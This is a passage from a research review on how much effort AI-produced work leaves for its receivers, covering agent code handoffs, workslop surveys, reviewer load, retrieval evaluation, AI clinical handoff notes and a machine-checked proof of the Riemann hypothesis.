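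Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment shows how much the effect of code quality depends on the next task. In the cleaner code, Claude Code returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, but it did not always use fewer tokens. In one Java project, the cleaner version replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the part it needed, and one task took 35% fewer input tokens. In another project, the clean-up added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged. One task there took 8% more input tokens in the cleaner version, even though an automated checker found far fewer problems in it.

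Chapados and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether tidier programs are easier and cheaper to change. Agents would write programs from unseen specifications, with or without complexity feedback, and then work through a long series of change requests. Researchers would measure how often the later changes succeed and what they cost. If the tidier programs did no better on either measure, there would be little reason to spend tokens on keeping erosion low.

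## Measuring the effort a handoff leaves to its receiver

Two handoffs score the same on success rate if the receiver finishes the task in both, even if one takes twice the work. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, for example, Claude Code passed equally often on clean and messy code but used fewer tokens on the clean version. A maintainer's decision to merge a patch also doesn't show whether the review took five minutes or an afternoon. Some studies therefore also measure the steps, tokens, money or hours the receiver uses.

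### How much work a record saves

KC and Budathoki measure the receiver's effort in steps and tokens. Their experiment on handoff debt varies only the record that comes with the frozen code. The first agent ran Qwen3.6-27B on 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks. KC and Budathoki interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed an edit, and after the first edit that followed a failed test. All 75 runs reached the first two moments and 31 reached the third, giving 181 handoff points. Each of three models of similar size then took over from every point under all four record conditions, for 2,172 runs in total.

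The table shows the share of tasks solved and the median number of events. An event is either an action by the receiver or the result of one, so 99 events are about 50 actions.

| Record | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Full log | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
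| Structured note | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

With a record, the median fell by between 20% and 59%. Comparing medians somewhat overstates the savings. When KC and Budathoki paired each run with the no-record run from the same handoff point, the savings were smaller in all nine comparisons. For Gemma with structured notes, the 95% interval for the paired saving is 1% to 18%. The figures also leave out the effort of writing the summaries and notes.

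The success rate rose less consistently. The full log raised it by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the receiver. Summaries and structured notes clearly helped only Devstral. Qwen and Gemma gained 1 to 5 points from them, which could be due to chance.

Much of Devstral's gain came from leaving finished work alone. At the 61 points where the code already solved the task, Devstral broke the solution 14 times without a record but only once with a summary. That difference of 13 accounts for most of the 17 extra tasks it solved with summaries. At the 110 points where the task was unfinished and nothing else was broken, summaries raised the number it solved only from 15 to 18.

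The full log is much longer than the other records. It brought the median opening prompt to 87,000 characters, compared with 7,200 without a record, yet it cut the total number of tokens in the receiver's prompts by at least half. An agent rereads its whole conversation before each action, so the number of actions matters as much as the length of the opening prompt:

total tokens read = actions × opening length + growth per action × actions × (actions − 1) ÷ 2

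Suppose a conversation opens at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,200 with each action. An agent that takes 50 actions reads a total of 1.57 million tokens. If a log raises the opening length to 22,000 tokens but cuts the work to 20 actions, the total falls to 668,000.

Records were especially useful after a failed test. A receiver can't tell from the files alone which test failed or why the first agent changed the code in response. At the 31 handoff points that followed a failed test, Devstral solved 6 tasks without a record and 12 with either the full log or a summary.

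### What the structured note contains

The structured note has 14 fields. A program fills in seven of them from the logs and the frozen code, and the first agent's model writes the other seven. The entries below are invented examples for an agent interrupted partway through the `kernS` repair.

| Filled in by | Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Whether the code has changed | Yes |
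| | Changed source files | The file that contains `kernS` |
| | Other files left behind | A script that reproduces the crash |
| | Test outcome since the last change | Failed |
| | Last test command | The command that runs the one-line test |
| | Evidence from that test | The result is not `2*x/(x-1)` |
| | State of the work | Unfinished |
| Model | Understanding of the problem | The function reads `kern` before giving it a value |
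| | Work completed | `kern` now always has a value |
| | Evidence observed | The crash no longer occurs |
| | Failures observed | The function returns the wrong expression |
| | Remaining uncertainty | Whether other inputs still work |
| | What may need undoing | The starting value chosen for `kern` |
| | Recommended next action | Check how the function uses `kern` later on |

Fixed fields make it harder to leave something out, but they can also cause a clue to be lost. In one task from Sphinx, only the receiver with the structured note succeeded. The note identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the unfinished fix. In a task from pytest, the receivers with the log and the summary succeeded, but the one with the structured note failed. That note left it unclear whether the tests had passed. These are single runs, so luck may have played a part. Still, a team that requires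 a structured note before accepting work should probably leave room in it for free text.

### The cost of switching to a stronger model

KC and Budathoki's three models are similar in size, but people often switch models mid-task because one is stronger or cheaper. They may *escalate* from a cheap model to a strong one when the cheap one gets stuck, or *downshift* to the cheap one once the hard part seems done.

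In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested handoffs from weaker to stronger models and the reverse on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They tried seven switch points, ranging from the point by which 5% of the first model's solo runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended to the point by which half had. The receiver always got the code as the first model left it, along with either the full log, a summary written by one of the two models, or only a message that another agent had worked on the task.

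Two formulas place each handoff between the weak model alone and the strong model alone:

quality recovery = (handoff's success rate − weak model's) ÷ (strong model's success rate − weak model's)

cost-savings retention = (strong model's cost − handoff's cost) ÷ (strong model's cost − weak model's cost)

Quality recovery is 0% if the handoff does no better than the weak model and 100% if it matches the strong one. Cost-savings retention is 100% if the handoff is as cheap as the weak model, 0% if it costs as much as the strong one, and negative if it costs more.

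Escalating from Haiku to Opus with the full log solved 69.2% of the tasks at $1.61 each, while Opus alone solved 79.2% at $0.72 and Haiku alone solved 60.7% at $0.40.

quality recovery = (69.2 − 60.7) ÷ (79.2 − 60.7) = 8.5 ÷ 18.5 = 46%

cost-savings retention = (0.72 − 1.61) ÷ (0.72 − 0.40) = −0.89 ÷ 0.32 = −278%

Ganz and colleagues report 47% and −285%, because they calculate both figures at each of the seven switch points and then average them.

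Switching from Haiku to Opus mid-task therefore closed less than half of the quality gap, at more than twice the cost of using Opus from the start. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus at the switch point would have been better. It would have solved 79.2% of tasks at $0.90 per task, including the money already spent on Haiku. The cost per solved task would have been $1.14, compared with $2.33 for the handoff.

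| | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Handoff with full log | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Handoff with first model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
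| Handoff with receiver's own summary | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Handoff without a record | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

The results for each model alone vary between columns because each comparison includes only tasks the first model was still working on at the switch point.

The full log was expensive because Opus had to keep rereading Haiku's long history at Opus prices. Each step after the switch cost 2.2 times as much as with Haiku's summary, and Opus took about the same number of steps either way. KC and Budathoki's receivers, by contrast, used fewer tokens with the log because it let them take far fewer steps.

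### Why a strong receiver may do better without the record

The best record to pass on depends on whether a strong model is taking over from a weak one or the reverse. Opus and Sol solved the most tasks when they got no record of the weak model's work, while Haiku and Luna solved the fewest when they got no record of the strong model's work.

Ganz and colleagues suggest that a weak model's log can lead the strong model to follow wrong turns it would not have taken itself. Without the log, the strong model can read the code and form its own view of the problem. A weak model can't easily do the same with a strong model's unfinished work, because the reasoning behind that work may be beyond its ability, so the strong model's log helps guide it.

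The step counts fit this account. Without a record, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as with a summary, and Luna took twice as many. Runs that escalated to Sol without a record averaged 25 steps in total, close to the 27 for abandoning the work and restarting. Sol probably redid most of the task, which would explain why its success rate came close to what it achieves alone. Ganz and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

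How the log was passed on may also have contributed. The receiver found the other model's turns in its own conversation, with no message about the switch, whereas KC and Budathoki labelled the log as another agent's history and told the receiver to check it.

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared putting the full history in the receiver's conversation with saving it as a file that the receiver could search. When a weaker model handed over to a stronger one, the file led to a higher success rate in 10 of 12 comparisons and the same rate in another. Both methods made the full history available, so some of the harm in such escalations seems to come from how the stronger model receives it. A designer may not have to choose between passing on everything and passing on nothing.

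The result also depends on when the receiver gets the full task description. SWE-bench Verified provides it at the start, but Ganz and colleagues also ran conversations in which the requirements arrived one at a time. In those conversations, escalation between the Claude models with the full log recovered 86% of the quality gap and kept 36% of the savings, while downshifting recovered only 31% of the gap and kept 53% of the savings. The receiver is the first model to get the complete task, so it helps if the receiver is the strong one.

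### What receivers recover from a record

Even with a good record, the receiver has to work out what to do next. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) presents HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks that separately test the abilities this requires. In 300 tasks, the receiver has to identify the code relevant to an unsolved issue, ten steps into another agent's work. In the other 739, which are synthetic, it has to continue a conversation, a series of tool calls or a progress report.

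Six models received either the end of the first agent's log or a structured record of the same length. The structured record kept 93% of the relevant file paths the first agent had come across, compared with 13% for the end of the log. All six models were better at finding the relevant code with the structured record.

Using the record correctly was harder. In one task, the first agent had already updated the address on an order, leaving only the final report. Both records included the completed update, but with the structured one, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 made the update again. Such repeats were rare (2 in 114 comparable runs), but small errors of other kinds were common. With the structured record, GPT-5.4 met 93% of the requirements on average, but met every requirement on only 52% of the tasks. That share rose to 58% with the full history and to 85% when the researchers supplied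 the correct final state, so working out what the history implied was a bigger obstacle than missing text.

The structured record's advantage on these tasks depends on the scoring. Under the benchmark's own rules, it raised the share of fully correct tasks by 7 to 12 points for every model. When the researchers also checked the order's status field, five of the six models did worse with the structured record than with the end of the log, although most of those losses could be due to chance.

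### When a weaker model can take over

In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues also looked for the right moment to downshift from a strong model to a weaker one. They examined tasks in which the weaker model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed when it took over at one point but succeeded when it took over later. Usually, by the later point, a substantial part of the solution existed, the strong model had run or inspected it, and the remaining work was narrow, such as one repair or a final check.

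The test results didn't have to be good for Qwen to succeed. In one task, the strong model had written a file compressor whose output crashed the decompressor, and Qwen failed when it took over at that point. The strong model went on to trace the fault to the way its code handled plus and minus signs, but didn't fix it. When Qwen took over after that diagnosis, it rewrote the compressor and solved the task.

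Li, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise such moments and switch automatically. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, they used it to hand work from five stronger models to GPT-5.6 Luna. Costs fell by 67% to 74%, and the success rate rose in four of the five pairs. With Claude Opus 5 as the first model, the success rate rose from 67.3% to 76.1% and the cost per task fell from $9.91 to $2.92. The savings with Qwen as the receiver look even larger, partly because the researchers count its running cost as zero.

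The signs are less certain than the savings. They come from selected pairs of runs, and in some pairs Qwen may just have been luckier the second time. In a comparison with Qwen as the receiver, switching at a fixed fraction of the run worked about as well as the trained detector. A live system can't use that rule, though, because no one knows in advance how long the run will be.

### Workslop

Surveys provide much of the evidence on how much effort people spend dealing with AI work they receive. In September 2025, researchers from Stanford University and BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, coined the word *workslop* for AI-generated memos, reports and emails that look polished but lack substance, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025).

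BetterUp's *The Hidden Costs of Workslop* summarizes its online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers. In the previous month, 40% had received workslop, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These amounts agree only if the $186 applies only to the 40% who received workslop, since 10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 is about $8.9 million. If it applied to everyone, the total would be about $22 million.

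The researchers calculated the cost from workers' own reports of their salaries and lost time, according to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem. Just above a description of the survey's method, it advertises its platform as a way to turn AI investments into performance gains.

Another survey, *Workslop*, found a similar share. Of 962 US desk workers, 38% had received workslop and lost around 3.4 hours a month to it, and 52.7% admitted to sending some. The agreement suggests the complaint is common, but both surveys rely on self-reports, so the second can't confirm the hours lost. It would also help to know how much time the same people lose to poor work colleagues write without AI, and how much time AI saves the senders.

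Workers' comments describe the extra effort more clearly. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as shifting work to the recipient, who had to check claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the job. Fourteen objected to senders who merely attach a warning that AI wrote the text and that it needs checking. The warning is honest, but the recipient still has to check the text, without the kind of evidence that KC and Budathoki's notes provide.

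### Reviewers at a company that doubled its output

Company records can show what happens to receivers without relying on their memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Output per developer had doubled by April 2026, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes did not rise.

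| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Reviewers handled most of the increase by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month.

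This is good evidence that faster writing left reviewers with more to do, but weaker evidence about how usable the code was. The revert rate counts only changes bad enough for someone to undo. If a developer loses a day to confusing code and then gets it working, the rate stays the same. Reviewers who look less closely may also miss faults that would have led to a revert. He and colleagues acknowledge that the revert rate doesn't capture defects or maintainability. They also can't attribute the whole doubling to AI, since developers chose when to start using it. They estimate that AI increased output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09.

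The study's closest measure of effort per handoff compares pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusted for size. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and drew about 9% more comments, but didn't go through more rounds of review. Elapsed time is a rough measure of effort, because a pull request may just be waiting for someone to look at it.

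However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. Automating the review may not make the work easier for people. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews.

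### Much more code, a few more releases

Across the software industry, much of the extra code developers write with AI tools does not lead to more releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to match each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits than their matches, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

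Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the people who still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, where code and human effort both start at 1:

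output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code rises by 180%, from 1 to 2.8, and human effort stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by no more than 26%. The full model has several stages, so these figures only illustrate how fixed human effort limits the gain.

The study provides little evidence about the quality of handoffs. Releases would lag behind commits even if AI-written code were easy to review, because reviewers have limited time. They would lag further if the code were hard to review, but the data can't separate the two causes. One release may also contain many more changes than another. Demirer and colleagues judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. They found more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in total use, which could mean that the extra apps are poor or that people haven't found them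 yet. To tell a shortage of reviewers from a poor handoff, researchers would need to know how long people actively work on AI-written and human-written changes of similar size. Neither Demirer and colleagues nor He and colleagues had that information.

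## Handoffs outside software: search results, clinical notes and proofs

Work other than code can also pass its check and still be of little use to the receiver. This can happen when search programs send documents to language models, when emergency doctors send notes to hospital wards, and now when AI systems give mathematicians proofs that a computer has checked but nobody has yet fully explained.

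### Scoring search results by the answers they produce

Many AI systems answer questions using *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search program, the retriever, picks passages from a large collection and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers usually grade the retriever on whether its passages are on topic. If the question is when a bridge opened, a passage about the bridge's design is on topic, but the model can't answer from it.

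*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) proposed eRAG, which scores each passage by how well the answering model does with that passage alone. The model answers the question using only the one passage, and a program labels the passage by comparing the answer with the known correct one. An ordinary retrieval measure, such as precision (the average label), then combines the labels into a score for the whole list of search results.

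Suppose a retriever returns passages A, B, C and D, and human labellers mark A, B and C as relevant. The model answers correctly from B alone and from D alone, but not from A or C. Precision is 75% with the human labels and 50% with eRAG's.

Salemi and Zamani then gave the model all 50 retrieved passages at once and checked which labels best tracked the quality of its answers. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two scores always rank questions in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows tau for precision with a standard keyword search as the retriever. The first three datasets contain questions, FEVER contains claims to verify, and Wizard of Wikipedia contains conversations.

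| Source of the labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human relevance labels | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A language model's relevance judgements | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Whether the passage contains the answer | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 | – | – |
| eRAG | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Across all the measures and both retrievers tested, tau ranged from 0.30 to 0.64 for eRAG and from 0.01 to 0.22 for the human labels.

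These figures probably make human judgement look worse than it is. The human labels applied to whole Wikipedia articles, so Salemi and Zamani had to count every 100-word passage of a relevant article as relevant. eRAG also has an advantage because it uses the same model and correct answers as the result it is supposed to predict. If the model can answer a question without retrieval, every passage seems useful and the final answer is right, whatever the retriever returned. The answering models were also small, with 60 million or 220 million parameters.

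eRAG ran about 2.5 times as fast as giving the model the whole list, since the cost of reading grows faster than the length of the text. But it needs a known correct answer, so it can grade a retriever on a benchmark but not on a live question.

### Passages that help together, mislead, or suit only one model

eRAG's correlation with the final result fell as the number of passages grew. Salemi and Zamani's explanation is that it scores passages separately, while the model combines them. Suppose a question asks where the director of a film was born. One passage names the director, and another gives the director's birthplace without mentioning the film. Neither is enough alone, so eRAG gives both a zero, and the retriever gets no credit for finding the one pair that works.

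Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering*, tried to give such passages credit. A reasoning model solved each question and cited the passages it used at each step, and a second model rated every passage from 1 to 5 by its role in the solution. They then trained a small model to predict these ratings. On HotpotQA, 88% of the small model's top two passages were required to answer the question, compared with 70% when GPT-4o ranked the passages by relevance. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 84.9% to 87.1%. On MuSiQue, a dataset with questions of up to four steps, the share of required passages rose from 46% to 62%, but the answers were no better (68.5%, against 69.0% with GPT-4o's ranking).

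Their trained model still reads one passage at a time. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) evaluates combinations of passages directly, and this helped more when fewer of the required passages were directly connected to the question.

eRAG also can't distinguish a passage that is merely useless from one that misleads, since both lead to a zero. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the irrelevant passages were ones that tempted a model to answer than when they were easy to dismiss. Standard retrieval measures give both lists the same score.

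Trappolini and colleagues' own measure uses the probability that the model, given one passage, answers the question instead of declining. This probability counts as usefulness for a relevant passage and as distraction for an irrelevant one. Leaving out a final rescaling, the simpler version of the measure is:

list score = (total usefulness − ⅓ × total distraction) ÷ number of passages

If the relevant passage has a probability of 0.9 and the other four have 0.1 each, the score is (0.9 − 0.13) ÷ 5 = 0.15. If the other four also have 0.9 each, the score falls to (0.9 − 1.2) ÷ 5 = −0.06. The measure's correlation with answer accuracy was up to 36% higher than that of standard measures.

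Human labels can be too strict as well. In *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026), a new way of choosing how many passages to pass on improved the answers even though precision fell. Some passages labelled irrelevant seem to have supplied partial facts or clarified which person or place the question referred to.

A passage that helps one model may not help another. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines a passage's usefulness as the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without it, so a passage doesn't count as useful if the model already answers correctly without it. On two of the paper's question sets, only about half of the passages people chose helped a given model.

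The table shows how often Qwen3-8B answered correctly on Natural Questions.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No passages | 24.7% |
| The top 20 search results | 58.4% |
| Passages chosen by people | 67.3% |
| Passages that each helped this model | 78.6% |

The last figure is an upper bound, because Zhang and colleagues selected those passages by checking which ones led to correct answers. All four models they tested did best with passages picked for them, next best with those picked by people, and worst with those picked for another model. Labels made by running one model can therefore be a worse guide for a different model than human judgement. A developer who replaces the answering model should run eRAG again.

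### Better evidence without clearly better answers

Running the answering model on every passage takes a lot of compute, so some developers ask another model whether each passage contains useful evidence. Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, tested whether this leads to better decisions. They had GPT-4.1 rate passages that people had already judged relevant, and gave retrievers no credit for those without enough evidence. The top-ranked retriever changed on four of five test collections.

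They then chose among 11 retrieval systems, using either the original relevance labels or the new evidence ratings, and compared the resulting answers on 18 topics. Two AI judges measured the share of essential facts in each answer. The table shows how much this share changed, in percentage points, when the researchers used the evidence ratings.

| Instructions to the answering model | Judged by Qwen3-30B | Judged by Claude Sonnet 5 |
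|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.7 (−6.2 to +5.0) | +0.2 (−2.4 to +2.6) |
| Cover many distinct facts | +5.8 (+2.0 to +10.7) | +3.2 (+0.7 to +5.9) |

The evidence ratings led to a better choice of retriever only when the answering model was told to use more of what it received. Neither kind of rating could predict which systems would answer better on a new topic. All 60 linear models that Ghosh and colleagues fitted did worse than predicting the average. These predictions compared systems within a topic, so differences in topic difficulty couldn't create a correlation, as differences in question difficulty may have done in Salemi and Zamani's test.

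In a final experiment, Ghosh and colleagues kept the retriever fixed and filtered its passages by the evidence ratings. As a control, they removed similar passages at random. Two people who didn't know which passages were which judged that 14 of the 15 passages kept only by the filter contained useful evidence, compared with 11 or 12 of the 15 kept only by the control. Qwen3-30B rated the answers from the filtered passages 2.9 points higher than those from the control, but Claude Sonnet 5's ratings of the same answers showed no difference.

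Eighteen topics are too few to settle which judge was right. But the disagreement is a problem for any method that grades a stage by its downstream result, because somebody still has to grade that result. The paired experiments on code used hidden tests to do this, but most written answers have only a judge's opinion.

### Emergency notes for hospital wards

When an emergency department admits a patient, its doctors often write a handoff note for the team on the ward. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system to draft these notes at a New York hospital. Fixed rules copied test results, vital signs and medications from the patient's record. A version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on 1,500 past cases wrote the rest, including the history, possible diagnoses and immediate plans.

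They compared the AI notes with physicians' notes in two ways. Automated scores measured how closely each note matched a reference note and how consistent it was with the patient's record. Three emergency physicians also rated both notes for 50 patients on scales from 1 to 5.

| Measure | AI notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the reference in two-word sequences | 0.322 | 0.088 |
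| Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| Consistency with the patient's record | 0.691 | 0.456 |
| Usefulness, rated by physicians | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness, rated by physicians | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Readability, rated by physicians | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Patient safety, rated by physicians | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The AI notes did better on every automated score, and the physicians' notes did better on every rating.

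The choice of reference explains part of this. The researchers used physicians' notes that they had corrected by hand, and they had trained the model on notes corrected in the same way, so the AI notes were likely to resemble the reference. Physicians also write in shorthand and jargon, which lowers the overlap but is rarely a problem for another doctor. And they include things they know that aren't in the record. This lowers their consistency score, although ward staff may need that information most, since they can't look it up.

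The AI notes' more serious faults were missing information and faulty logic. No note received a safety rating of 1, the score for a threat to life. The raters gave the AI notes a 2 for incompleteness in 8.7% of ratings and for faulty logic in 7.3%, and never gave the physicians' notes a 2 for either. They found only five invented details, all with little or no risk. These safety ratings describe a worst case in which the note reaches the ward unedited. For usefulness, the raters imagined a physician editing the note first, and even then only 72% of the ratings for AI notes were 4 or 5, compared with 88% for physicians' notes.

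The three raters were co-authors who had helped design the system. They were emergency physicians, who write such notes, rather than the ward doctors who receive them. Their ratings predict problems, as a maintainer's verdict on a patch does. Llama 2 is also long out of date, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the gap. The conflict between text scores and doctors' ratings is the more lasting result, because a newer model can also score high on overlap while leaving out something important.

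Later studies changed parts of this design. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had emergency physicians compare AI and human summaries of 99 visits without knowing who had written them. Emergency doctors use these one-sentence summaries themselves, so the raters were similar to the people who would receive them. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 test cases with and without an AI draft. This tests how useful the draft is to the doctor who edits it, but not how useful the finished note is to the people who rely on it.

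Researchers could test Hartman and colleagues' notes more directly by giving ward doctors either the AI note or the physician's note for the same past patient. Each doctor would write the first day's orders, and reviewers who knew how the case turned out would count the omissions from those orders.

### A correct proof that is hard to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. He had found the proof with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how it came with a four-page note and no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

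Other people confirmed within about a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. The theorem matched a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs accepted the proof. These checks cover every step of the argument, whereas a test suite only samples a program's behaviour. Any trouble mathematicians have with this proof therefore can't come from a hidden error, which makes it an unusually clean example of work that is correct but hard to use.

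Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* offers a guide that he wrote with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about prime numbers and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof has no such gaps, but a reader who wants to know why the inequality holds still has to read the code.

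The code is hard to navigate. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of its 175,187 files, uses an automatic classifier to sort them by field of mathematics. The classifier agrees with a language model's reading of the same file only about half the time. Another outside guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and traces its difficulty to a single estimate.

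On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewrite, also made with Claude, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. The compact edition is roughly 1/220 the length of the original and proves identical statements, and Rubinstein reports that it also passed all its checks. As with the two `kernS` patches, both versions pass, even if one is much easier to read. Length isn't a reliable measure of readability either, since the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

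How much this matters depends on what the receiver wants to do. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a mathematician who wants to drop that assumption needs only the final statement, so any of the versions will do. Someone who wants to use the method on another problem has to understand the ideas, and a four-page note gives them very little to work from.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

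Two months before this proof appeared, 25 Fields Medalists signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration about AI companies' work on famous problems. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In their account, a new proof becomes usable through years of talks, discussion and simplification, and ideally ends up in a textbook that students can follow. They object that companies often rush to announce solutions without taking the time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. The mathematicians who receive these solutions then have to do that work themselves.

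Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He accepts that many people may have to work together to interpret an AI's proof, but doesn't think this is necessarily a fault. Humans proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the proof fills thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb.

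Nguyen is right that a valuable proof can still be too much for one reader. But some of the burden in the Riemann case was avoidable, since a team working with Claude removed more than 99% of the lines in five days. That weakens the case for leaving all the tidying to the recipients. The medallists' main worry remains, because nobody has yet measured whether mathematicians learn the ideas faster from the shorter code.

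Mathlib's reviewers check more than whether Lean accepts a contribution. They also check whether a result is general enough, follows the library's naming rules and has documentation, because other people will build on it and somebody will have to repair it when the library changes. The communities' certificate for the Riemann proof covers only correctness. Tau Ceti, a project described on Lean's website, is trying to produce reusable mathematics with AI from the start. People set its roadmaps, AI contributors write and review the code, and Lean checks the proofs. Since the reviewers are AI systems, their standard for reusable code may differ from a mathematician's.

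### How soon the result appears and who can stand in for the receiver

| Receiver | When the downstream result appears | Possible stand-in for the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model | Within seconds or minutes | None needed, since developers can run the model itself |
| Ward doctor | After hours or days, mixed with the effects of other care | Other doctors working on past cases |
| Mathematician | After months, years or decades | An AI that tries to reuse the proof |

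eRAG is practical because a developer can run an answering model thousands of times on different passages. But nobody can treat the same patient twice to compare two notes, and a bad outcome may have nothing to do with the handoff. Having doctors work on past cases avoids both problems, but their time is expensive. Hartman's team spent more than 200 hours correcting the training notes and rating the notes for 50 patients. A language model could read the notes instead and answer questions such as which treatment is due next. It would be a useful substitute only if it missed the same things that ward doctors miss, which researchers would have to test first.

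Building on a proof is one use that an AI can test. Researchers could ask it to prove related theorems in Lean, starting once from the original files and once from the compact edition, much like the paired experiments on code. If it succeeded more often or used fewer resources with one version, that version would be easier for machines to build on.

That experiment wouldn't reveal whether people can learn from the proof. According to the medallists, some mathematical ideas take decades or centuries to become tools for the whole population, which is too late to help anyone choose between two versions. An earlier sign would be whether graduate students who had studied one version could explain why the main inequality holds and apply the method to a problem they hadn't seen.

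## Finding the stage that caused a failure

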